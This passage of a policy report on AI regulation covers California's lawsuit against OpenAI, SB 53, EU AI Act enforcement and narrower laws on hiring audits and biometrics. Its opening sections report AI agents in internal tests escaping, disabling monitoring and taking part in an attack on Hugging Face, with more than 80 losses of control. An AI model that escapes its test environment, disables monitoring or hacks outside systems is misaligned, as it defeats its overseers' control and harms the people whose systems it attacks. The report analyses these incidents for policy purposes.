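Bonta alleges that OpenAI deceived the public by saying it tested experimental models in secure environments, under strict control and constant oversight, when it knew or should have known otherwise. He also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and, in the weeks before the attack, missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta also cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents inside the company had disabled monitoring.

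In the nuisance claim, Bonta argues that testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards threatens every computer connected to the internet, and that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. The claim doesn't depend on anything OpenAI said, so a developer that had published nothing about safety could face it too.

These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes them. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, and that the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Other evidence supports his first point. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed unauthorized access by their own models, and Johnson (2026) notes in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that METR told Congress many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems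 to monitor models in testing, or on written instructions to restrain them. But the fact that a problem is industry-wide isn't a legal defense if OpenAI told the public it had solved it.

The investigation has already produced information that SB 53 did not. According to Xinhua, OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but acknowledged more than 80 to investigators. Bonta complains that OpenAI gave little detail and answered the subpoenas mostly with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If a court orders OpenAI to hand over more, officials may learn what its staff knew before July.

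### Why the older laws may be stronger

Under the Unfair Competition Law, Bonta is seeking up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. At that rate, 400 violations by one defendant would equal SB 53's maximum of $1 million. California courts have often counted violations by the number of people who received a misleading statement. If a court found that OpenAI had misled 100,000 Californians and counted each as a violation, the maximum would be $250 million per defendant. This figure illustrates how the law works and is not a forecast, because judges have wide discretion over the amount and Bonta would have to prove whom the statements reached.

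The court orders could matter more than the money. Bonta wants OpenAI to stop the practices and give up the profits from them, remove the danger, and repay money it obtained improperly. An order requiring better isolation or outside monitoring during tests, which isn't available under SB 53's own penalty section, would directly change what a developer does.

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and about whether a large developer is following its framework. Bonta may have relied on the older Unfair Competition Law for several reasons. SB 53's ban exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. OpenAI could also argue that a promise of secure testing concerned ordinary cybersecurity, which the ban doesn't cover. A claim of fraud under the Unfair Competition Law requires only that a statement was likely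 to deceive the public, so a company can lose even if it did not intend to deceive anyone.

Private plaintiffs can also sue under the older law. On November 12, four days before Bonta sued, the advocacy groups Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks court orders rather than damages. Unlike the Attorney General, the groups have to show that they lost money or property, because they are private plaintiffs.

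### Whether published promises made the deception claim possible

Bonta's deception claim depends on OpenAI's published assurances about its safety practices, which suggests an indirect way for a disclosure law to work. The law requires a company to describe its safeguards, and if the description is false, an official can punish the company under an older law against deception.

This counts as an effect of SB 53 only if OpenAI would have said less without it. The company published its framework in December 2023, two years before the act took effect. Bonta writes that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade while assuring users that it had appropriate safeguards. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to make such statements, since its customers want to know that its products are safe. Most of the statements that could support a deception claim would probably have been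 made without the act.

One could test this by listing each statement that Bonta calls misleading, and when and where OpenAI first made it. A statement that appears only in a framework or report required by SB 53 would be good evidence for the indirect effect, while one that OpenAI had been repeating on its blog since 2024 would be evidence against it.

Lawsuits in other states also suggest that prosecutors can act without a law like SB 53. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Florida's Attorney General sued OpenAI in June, arguing that it had released ChatGPT without knowing whether it was safe. At least eight states have sued over harm to ChatGPT's users. These cases are only loosely comparable to Bonta's, because they concern a product that millions of people use, while his lawsuit concerns tests inside the company. Injured users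 can describe what a chatbot told them, but a prosecutor challenging internal testing has fewer sources and may depend more on the company's own account.

SB 53's main contribution may come later, if deception suits become common. A developer's lawyers will then advise it to say less about safety, and without the act it could take its framework down. SB 53 requires a large developer to keep a framework public, cover the required topics and publish a report with each new frontier model. The developer could still use vague language, which is safer under both SB 53 and deception law. Courts tend to treat a general boast such as "we take safety seriously" as too vague to deceive anyone, while "we monitor every test continuously" is a factual claim that a prosecutor can disprove. If officials sue more often over specific promises, the public will have more need for rules about how specific a framework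 must be.

### Attempts to strengthen the act

On August 22, Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI thought SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards". Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI had opposed the act. Legislators had little time to respond because their session ended on August 31, and new bills on the subject would normally have to wait until 2027.

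Legislators passed dozens of other bills on AI and privacy on the last day. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), AB 1405 and SB 813 make California the third state with a framework for recognizing independent AI auditors, after Connecticut and Virginia. This could eventually supply the inspectors that SB 53 lacks, but the two bills only recognize auditors, whereas Illinois requires frontier developers to hire them. The definition of a critical safety incident, which had caused the trouble in July, appears unchanged.

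The governor's office has defended SB 53 as a law designed to be updated, and the act does require regular reviews. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, which determine the models and companies the act covers. The review doesn't have to cover the definition of a critical safety incident, the part of the law that failed to apply in July. Only the legislature can change that definition.

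Newsom had earlier been franker about the act's limits, saying that the bill "does a little, not enough", as quoted in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). On November 18, two days after Bonta sued, the governor's office announced what it called next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Mandatory standards would go well beyond disclosure, because companies would no longer choose all of the promises they have to keep. But a governor can't add them to SB 53 by announcement, so the useful evidence will be a bill that sets a minimum standard and names somebody to check compliance.

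### The case for "trust but verify"

SB 53's approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom's academic experts wrote after he vetoed SB 1047. They called it "trust but verify" because companies manage their own risks and officials check the companies' claims. In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment published a long guide to carrying out this approach, in which Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53 as a first step.

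Because AI changes so quickly, they argue, a legislature that acts early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave the public exposed to serious harm. They see a disclosure law as a way to address both risks, because it produces evidence that legislators can use to write better rules. They accept that California still has to make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and that it needs more organizations able to evaluate models. They also want the state to prepare for AI systems that could fully automate AI research.

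Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* is more skeptical of regulation but reaches a similar conclusion. It praises the act for avoiding fixed technical requirements and pre-release approvals, and predicts that frameworks and incident reports will give policymakers the information they need to refine the law.

Both arguments claim evidence as the benefit of SB 53, so they should be judged by the evidence it produces. Incident reporting started poorly. The most important AI safety event of the year fell outside the reporting duty, according to the officials who run it. Legislators learned about it from OpenAI, Hugging Face and two nonprofits, and the count of more than 80 losses of control came from the Attorney General's investigation. The record on frameworks is somewhat better, since a public document let the Midas Project challenge a release within days, although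 the challenge seems to have had no effect.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, had predicted much of this in November 2025, writing that the act offers no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement would rest on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. In 2026, most verification happened outside the statute, which relied on trusting developers.

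Supporters can fairly answer that one year is too short to judge the act. Some of its most useful information may be in the confidential risk summaries that large developers send to the state, and officials may have learned from those summaries to ask better questions. The Carnegie guide might also help, because one of its writers, Michael Chen, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services. Another writer, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has moved to Anthropic, and a member of the guide's advisory group now works at OpenAI. The contributors' expertise makes the guide valuable, but some of them now work for the state office that receives the reports or for companies that file them, so their confidence in the approach is weaker evidence than results would be.

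The Office of Emergency Services' first yearly summary of critical safety incidents is due soon. If it lists none, readers will have trouble telling whether nothing met the definitions in 2026 or something did and the company did not report it. The office could make an empty summary informative by adding how many reports it received, how many it judged to fall below the threshold, and which part of the definition those reports did not meet.

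## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2025

The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose AI models started on August 2, 2025, but the European Commission could not fine anyone for breaching them until August 2, 2026. If companies changed their conduct mainly around the second date, the threat of enforcement probably mattered more than the duty itself. An evaluator can't easily make this comparison for SB 53, because its duties and penalties began on the same day.

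| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models that reach the market from this date |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission's power to fine providers of those models; marking of AI output by new systems |
| December 2, 2026 | Marking by systems already on the market; new bans on AI for sexual images of people without their consent and for child sexual abuse material |
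| August 2, 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| December 2, 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses in areas such as education, biometrics and migration |
| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in physical products |

Older systems got four extra months for marking but not for the Act's other transparency rules, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The law firm Sorainen reports that an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed certain rules for high-risk AI to December 2027 and August 2028. Lawmakers did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

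### The code of practice and who signed it

The Act describes providers' duties in general terms. In July 2025, the Commission published a code of practice that explains how to meet them. Providers can choose whether to sign the code, whose three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. In July 2025, Meta refused to sign any of it, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

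A company that signs the code commits to describing in its safety framework, among other things, who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance that it is managed soundly. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gives a detailed checklist for this commitment, but it appeared in October 2026, more than a year after the code. Companies that signed early had to work out the details themselves.

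There is little evidence so far that signing improved the frameworks, beyond Google's addition of harmful manipulation. An evaluator could learn more by checking each company's frameworks from before and after July 2025 for the four responsibilities, using Meta as a rough comparison. For one duty, an evaluator can already compare companies that signed with companies that didn't.

### Training-data summaries before and after the power to fine

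Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of the content it used for training, using a template from the AI Office. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary should help copyright holders and others exercise their rights. It is easy to check whether a provider has published one.

In January 2026, five months after the duty began, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for all published summaries (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They found four, all from small or noncommercial developers or less prominent companies, and an unlabeled Microsoft file that resembled the template. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI had apparently published none. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where two of the three researchers work, has continued the count.

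| | Summaries found | Models that seem to lack a required summary |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 5, including the Microsoft file | Not counted |
| August 7, 2026 | 39 | 20 |
| Later in 2026 | 80 | 46 |

The August figures come from the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), and the last row comes from its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*.

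The best-known companies waited until the last moment to publish their training data summaries. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, which Tech Policy Press published in the spring, reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI still had no summary that used the template. The blogger Kieran Maynard later found none from Anthropic, Mistral or xAI. He was writing no earlier than June 2026, since Fable 5 was Anthropic's flagship model at the time. On August 7, five days after the Commission gained the power to fine, the lab had summaries from all five companies.

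This is some of the best evidence that enforcement powers changed what AI developers do. These companies published almost no summaries in the duty's first five months, before those powers applied. Another law is an unlikely cause, because only the EU prescribes this template. Maynard thinks the lack of summaries reflected the Act's timetable more than defiance, since models from before August 2025 don't need one until August 2027. That later deadline applies to many older models, but not to Fable 5. The companies may also have needed time to understand a new form. Google and OpenAI told the news outlet Euractiv in January that they were still working on their summaries, although a Swiss research project and a Polish volunteer group had completed theirs by then.

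Signing the code was a poor predictor of whether a company would publish a summary. The date from which companies could be fined mattered more. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticized OpenAI, Google and Mistral, which had all signed, for releasing new models without proper summaries. xAI had rejected the transparency chapter but published a summary by August, and Meta, which had rejected the whole code, appears in the later count. IBM signed the code, yet the tracker lists several of its models as missing a summary.

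The number of summaries doubled after August 7, but companies also released more models. Summaries made up 66% of the August list (39 of 59) and 63% of the later one (80 of 126). These shares are rough because one summary can cover several models and the lab calls its list of missing summaries preliminary. For example, the lab lists the summary for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face incident, as missing, but acknowledges that OpenAI might not have to publish a separate summary if it built Sol on a model that already has one.

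### What the summaries contain

Blankvoort and colleagues score each summary on up to 242 points, such as whether the provider gives a contact and names its data sources, then grade it separately for transparency and usefulness. The Swiss project Apertus earned an A and an A+ in January. Later in the year, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta received a C or C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness on every model graded.

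The parts a copyright holder needs are often the weakest. Most providers say they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but don't say which version, so nobody can check whether it included a particular page. In August, the lab found no provider that named the websites it had crawled itself, although the template asks for them. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter illegal content, which leaves open whether it did. The lab concludes that most providers are trying to "box-tick" their way past the duty.

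That is close to paper compliance, but the grading is strict. Blankvoort and colleagues count the template's optional fields as mandatory to reward companies that fill them in, so a C doesn't mean a company broke the law. Some top scorers also had less to explain. Bria AI, for example, trains only on licensed data, for which the template requires relatively little detail. The summaries have changed what companies publish, but they don't show that any company changed what it trains on.

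### Marking AI output

Since August 2, 2026, providers of new systems that generate text, images, audio or video have had to mark the output so that software can detect it. A separate voluntary code covers this duty. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) report in *Watermarks Without Verification* that about 190 organizations had signed the code by that date, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta.

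The clearest response came from Anthropic, which announced that every Claude model released after August 2 would watermark its text and that users could not turn this off. In *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the company presents the watermark as a way to meet its commitments under the code. The marking applies worldwide, according to the United Nations University, so the Act has affected text that people generate and read outside the EU.

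Anthropic probably wouldn't have started watermarking text in August 2026 without a law. The change was unpopular, and some users canceled their subscriptions. A free tool that claimed to remove the watermark collected more than 10,000 endorsements on the software site GitHub within a week. OpenAI had built a text watermark by 2024 but decided not to release it, which suggests that companies saw little commercial reason to offer one. The rule on text required less of Google, which had watermarked text from its Gemini models since 2024.

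The copyright research center CREATe points out that a similar California law took effect on the same day. California's law covers images, audio and video but not text, so the EU rule is the more likely cause of the text watermark. The two laws overlap on images, so their effects on image marks are much harder to tell apart.

Compliance is hard to measure because outsiders can't recognize the watermark without its secret key. When a model writes, it usually has several acceptable choices for the next word, and the watermark uses the key to favor some of them slightly. Readers don't notice, but software with the key can count how often the favored words appear and recognize the pattern in a long enough passage.

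Nemecek and colleagues therefore couldn't test Claude or Gemini, so they tested the published version of Google's method, on which Anthropic based its own, on two models that anyone can download. In ordinary prose, the watermark affected quality no more than rerunning the model with a different random seed. In computer code, it lowered correctness by three percentage points on one model and by too little to measure on the other. But detection in code was close to guessing, because the next word in code is often nearly fixed, which leaves few alternatives that could carry the watermark. So a company could watermark all its output, as promised, and still produce a lot of code that no detector recognizes.

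The Act calls for marking that is effective, interoperable, robust and reliable. Souverain (2025), in *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe*, compared the available methods for text and found none that met all four criteria. The Act requires them only as far as is technically feasible, so regulators will have to decide what that means before they can say that a weak watermark breaks the law.

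The deadline for older systems passed on December 2, 2026, too recently for a reliable count of how many met it. Anthropic has promised a public detection tool. If other companies offer one too, researchers could generate text with each system and check how much of it the company's tool recognizes, though they would still depend on tools that the companies control.

### How often developers on the Hugging Face platform mention the Act

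Most developers of AI models are much smaller than these companies, and many publish their work on the Hugging Face platform. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched the platform's public records for references to the Act. Their search covered over four million repository cards (pages that describe a model, dataset or demonstration app), one million discussions, and 73 million commits (short notes that developers attach to changes).

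The search found 2,000 cards, 73 discussions and 1,259 commits with a possible reference. Two coders read all of them independently and sorted them into categories. More than half were not in English or were false matches, such as "AIA" used as the code for Arosi, a language of the Solomon Islands.

That left 1,394 cards, 41 discussions and 132 commits. About one card in 3,000 named the Act. Of the 1,394 cards, 1,128 (81%) contained a short statement about compliance or responsibility, often only a sentence or two. Some owners declared that their model complied, while others said users were responsible for obeying EU law. The statements were mostly about who was responsible rather than what anyone had done. Another 137 cards belonged to resources about the Act, such as a chatbot trained on its text.

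Nine cards included an argument that the Act didn't apply. One owner relied on a computing threshold as if it were law, though it appears only in the Commission's nonbinding guidelines. Fifteen of the 41 discussions contained an accusation that someone had violated the Act, but one user had started ten of those 15, and other users reported three of the ten as spam.

The coders chose the same category for 96% of the records. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when coders always agree, was 0.93 overall, 0.91 for cards, 0.89 for commits and 0.79 for discussions. The overall figures may slightly overstate the coding's reliability because they include the false matches, many of which were easy to recognize. The main result would hold even with a fair number of errors.

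The one-in-3,000 figure is not a compliance rate, because a company can comply without naming the Act, for example by publishing a training-data summary or a copyright policy. Many models on the platform are small or specialized and have no duties under the general-purpose rules, and free open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from some of them. The search also missed private repositories and statements in other languages. It covered a single period, up to September 2026, so it can't show whether references increased after the duties began.

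One discussion does describe a change in conduct. The owners of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two older image models, wrote that they had retired them, partly to prepare for the Act's requirements in 2026. They also said they were tidying up their range of models, so they might have retired these two anyway.

Two smaller studies, both cited by Mojica-Hanke and colleagues, looked at what the cards contain. Kapitsaki examined 11,682 cards for popular datasets and found that 3.47% described where the data came from and 6.81% had a section on bias and limitations. Mamirov and colleagues scored 100 model cards and found that they usually gave technical details but mostly lacked information on safety and on how to interpret the model's results. Both studies used requirements that the Act sets for high-risk systems. These requirements are not yet in force, so the results don't measure compliance,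 but they could serve as a baseline for December 2027.

An older study by Liang and colleagues found that 44% of models on the platform had a card, compared with 66% in the 2026 study. This rise is poor evidence of the Act's effect, because the newer study counted any card, however empty, and the platform had changed in many other ways.

### The AI Office's first requests

The Commission planned to rely on alerts from independent scientists in the year before it could fine anyone, according to Bertuzzi's *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (2025). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the Commission's supervision in that period as very cooperative.

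The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, three weeks after gaining its new powers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that more than 30 companies had to explain how they follow the copyright rules, including companies that had published no training-data summary or had ignored informal questions. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to explain how they stop people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside testers, and how they monitor use after release. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then fine the company for not answering.

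These requests may have prompted some of the later summaries. As of August 7, the AI Accountability Lab had found a summary from only one Chinese company, MiniMax. It later listed ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent as well. But the Commission hasn't said which companies it wrote to, and these three companies may already have been preparing their summaries.

The AI Office then turned to the summer's security incidents. OpenAI had already reported the Hugging Face incident to the EU as a serious incident, although Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required this. California's officials learned of it from public disclosure. The code of practice may explain the difference, because OpenAI had signed it and it lists serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable even if no one is hurt. If so, signing the code changed what OpenAI told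 a regulator.

OpenAI and Anthropic had also given the AI Office documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, recounts a Euronews report, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), that the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. By late November, the Commission had asked for more. According to a spokesperson, it wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment and security practices in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

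The last question is the one an evaluator would ask. If the Commission published even a summary of the answers, outsiders could compare the dates of the changes with those of the incidents and the requests. Until then, the requests show that the AI Office can make developers explain themselves, but outsiders can't tell whether it has made any model safer.

The Commission had announced no fine or formal proceeding against a general-purpose model provider by early December 2026. Four months is a short time for a case of this kind, and the procedural rules were still in draft in October. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the draft would give the Commission five years to impose a fine and restart that period after certain investigative steps, up to a limit of ten years. Under these rules, a company that has heard nothing by 2027 could still be fined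 later.

Staff may limit the AI Office more than time does. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work*, 40 of the office's 140 staff deal with AI safety. Uuk summarizes an open letter to EU leaders that complains that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and calls for the EU to build the capacity to check them.

### Whether the Act covers tests of unreleased models

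Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Office could punish OpenAI or Anthropic for incidents during internal tests. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) sets out the argument that it couldn't. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A "provider" is a company that places a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. On this reading, the duties to assess risks, secure the model and report incidents don't begin until release, however dangerous the model is before then.

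The strongest reply is that the Act's section on systemic risk requires providers to reduce risks from developing a model as well as from selling it, which would achieve little if providers' duties began only at release. The Hugging Face incident also complicates OpenAI's position, because one of the models was unreleased but the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, belonged to a family that OpenAI was bringing to market that summer. The company might owe duties for one model but not the other, even though agents running on both took part in the same attack.

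No court has ruled on this. The AI Office has asked questions despite the uncertainty, but a company facing a large fine would have good reason to raise the issue. The three American state laws avoid most of the problem because they cover a developer from the start of training.

### Why lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules

The AI Omnibus delayed the rules for high-risk uses by 16 months and those for AI in physical products by a year. Critics could see the delays as a sign that the Act was losing force before its most burdensome rules took effect. Defenders can answer that companies had not yet received the standards and guidance they needed to comply.

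There is good evidence that the guidance wasn't ready. A presentation from Danish Standards (2025) describes the European standards for high-risk systems as unfinished in November 2025, nine months before the original start date. The Act required the Commission to explain by February 2026 which uses count as high-risk, but according to Mondaq's *AI Round Up August 2026* (2026), the final guidelines were not expected until the end of the year. In November 2026, the Commission was still collecting comments on a template for one of the required assessments. A company that tried to comply on the original date would have had to guess at much of what the Act required.

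However, missing standards made compliance harder but not impossible, because the Act doesn't require companies to use them. Lawmakers could have started with a few simple duties. EU institutions were partly responsible for the delay that became the reason for postponement.

*The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53*, published by IP and Legal Filings, reports that lawmakers refused industry requests to delay the general-purpose rules on copyright and training data. Lawmakers also added the new bans that took effect in December 2026. If support for the whole Act had been collapsing, the general-purpose rules would have been an obvious target, since the companies they cover are rich and well represented in Brussels. The template and code for those rules already existed, so the decision to keep them on schedule fits the explanation about readiness better than a collapse in support.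 However, copyright holders were also organized and had a motive to defend the training-data rules.

A second postponement would be a better test. If the standards are finished by the middle of 2027 and lawmakers still delay, they can no longer use their strongest justification, that the standards aren't ready. Companies have also learned that the Act's dates can move. A developer that spent money to be ready for August 2026 gained little over one that waited, which may affect how early both prepare for December 2027.

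## What narrower AI laws show: hiring audits, biometric data and training-data disclosure

Outsiders can see very little of what happens inside a frontier developer's test environments, but they can more easily check compliance with some narrower laws. Three examples are New York City's law on hiring software (in force since July 2023), Illinois's 2008 law on biometric data such as fingerprints and face scans, and California's law on training data (in force since January 2026).

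### Hiring audits in New York City

Local Law 144 covers employers that use software to score or rank people for hiring or promotion. Every year, the employer must have an independent auditor check the software for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, and must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell candidates that it uses the software. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

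The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the software advances 40% of men and 28% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. A ratio below 0.8 warrants further scrutiny under a rule of thumb in US discrimination law. But Local Law 144 only requires employers to publish the ratio, however low it is.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked how many employers had published these audits. In fall 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had posted both. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

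The researchers couldn't call any of these missing audits a violation. The city's rules cover software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including human judgment. The law can therefore cover one employer but not another that uses the same software. Outsiders can't see how much weight a hiring manager gives the output, so in practice each employer decides whether the law applies to it. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' follow-up emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

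An employer may also have no visible audit because it doesn't use covered software, is waiting for an auditor, or has hidden the report deep in its website. The researchers call this "null compliance" because the public can't tell whether the employer has broken the law. This uncertainty also makes it impossible to calculate a compliance rate. The 14 employers that posted audits would represent full compliance if they were the only ones of the 267 using covered software, but 10% compliance if 140 used it.

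Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. But in a companion study, people who work in the auditing industry said that many hiring tools fall below that level. Some auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to post it. That decision may be rational, because a low ratio on an employer's website could help someone sue it for discrimination, while hiding the audit would cost at most $547,500 a year if the city counted one violation a day. The published audits therefore probably make hiring software look fairer than it is.

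One employer told the researchers that it had complied by no longer using such software for jobs in New York City. This is a real change in conduct, but a search for audits would have shown only that the employer had posted none.

### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints. But when the auditors called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints about hiring software, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement,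 NYC Promises Improvements*.

The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. The department had taken the companies from lists of employers with published audits, so its review covered those that had done the most to comply and left out any that had posted no audit.

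The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread noncompliance. This is weak reassurance, because the law makes noncompliance hard to detect and most phone complaints were probably not reaching the department. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but it declined to look for violations beyond those in complaints or to study why it received so few complaints. Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that it had this power and rarely used it.

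The department has since become more active overall. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that it has more money and staff, and that its new commissioner, Sam Levine, has brought an aggressive approach from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The department enforces many other laws, so it is unclear how much of this effort will go to hiring software. Repeating the 2023 search would show whether more employers post audits, but not how many are legally required to.

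### Private lawsuits under Illinois's biometric law

Under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, a company must get a person's written consent before collecting a fingerprint, voiceprint or face scan. It must also publish a policy on when it will delete the data. Anyone whose rights the company violates can sue for $1,000, or $5,000 if the violation was reckless or intentional, plus legal fees. In 2019, the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that plaintiffs don't have to prove any further harm. The case concerned a 14-year-old whose thumbprint the Six Flags amusement park had taken for a season pass.

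Few people used the law until 2015, when lawyers sued Facebook over software that recognized faces in photos and suggested whom to tag. Facebook settled for $650 million. Google paid $100 million over face grouping in Google Photos, and TikTok paid $92 million to settle a group of cases that included other privacy claims. The railroad BNSF paid $75 million over truck drivers' fingerprints after losing the first jury trial under the law.

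Facebook announced in November 2021 that it would shut down its face recognition system and delete the face data of more than a billion people. The Illinois settlement probably contributed, but Facebook was also under a 2019 FTC order and faced public criticism, so an evaluator can't credit the whole change to Illinois's law.

Products and features that companies withhold only in Illinois are better evidence, because what the companies offer in other states shows fairly directly what they would have done without the law. Sony sells Aibo, a robot dog that recognizes faces, in other states but not in Illinois, and Google's Nest cameras don't offer face recognition there.

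Clearview AI, which built a face search engine from billions of photos copied from the web, is a closer parallel to today's AI developers. In 2022, it settled a suit by the American Civil Liberties Union by agreeing to stop offering its database to most private companies nationwide and not to sell access to Illinois police for five years. It kept the database and continued to serve police elsewhere. A later class settlement gave the people in the photos a 23% stake in the company instead of cash, so their compensation depends on how well the company does.

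Texas has a similar law that only its attorney general can enforce. The state brought its first case in 2022, more than a decade after passing the law, when private plaintiffs in Illinois had already been suing for years. But Texas then obtained $1.4 billion from Meta, more than twice the Illinois settlement. The Texas law may have had some effect even before anyone enforced it. In 2018, Google withheld from both states an app feature that matched users' selfies with paintings. A biometric law can therefore matter without private suits, but enforcing it then depends on an official deciding to act.

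### Who gained from the lawsuits

Critics object that the Illinois law has benefited lawyers more than it has protected people. In the Facebook case, the lawyers received $97.5 million, or 15% of the settlement, while each person with an approved claim received just under $400, though the claimants together received much more than the lawyers. In suits against employers, lawyers have often received about a third of the settlement.

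A more serious criticism is that many of the suits were against ordinary employers whose workers clocked in with a fingerprint, and nobody had stolen or misused the prints. An employer could comply by publishing a deletion policy and having each worker sign a form, then keep using the same clock. If it never deletes the prints as promised, this is paper compliance. Defenders of the law answer that a person can't replace a stolen fingerprint and that companies should ask before collecting one. But a worker who needs the job may feel unable to refuse.

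The possible damages also became much larger than most people would consider proportionate. In a 2023 case against the hamburger chain White Castle, the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that every scan without consent was a separate violation. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to about 9,500 workers, or about $1.8 million each. The court suggested that legislators clarify the law, and in August 2024 they limited each person to one award when a company repeatedly collects the same data in the same way. Under that limit, 9,500 workers could receive at most $9.5 million for negligent violations or $47.5 million for reckless or intentional ones.

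The amendment removed the threat of ruinous damages but kept the right to sue. A large company may now find it cheaper to risk a lawsuit than to withdraw a profitable product. If companies start selling products in Illinois that they previously withheld, that would suggest the amendment weakened the law's effect on conduct as well as reducing excessive awards.

Private suits can also discourage harmless uses of technology. In 2022, Meta turned off some face filters in Illinois and Texas, though it said the filters didn't use face recognition. Someone who judged the law only by which products companies withdrew would count this as a success, even if the filters posed no risk to privacy.

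### Training-data summaries in California

California's AB 2013, passed in 2024, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data. It applies to systems released since January 1, 2022, whatever the developer's size. The summary must cover 12 topics, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). They include the sources or owners of the datasets, when the developer collected the data, and whether it includes personal information or copyrighted material.

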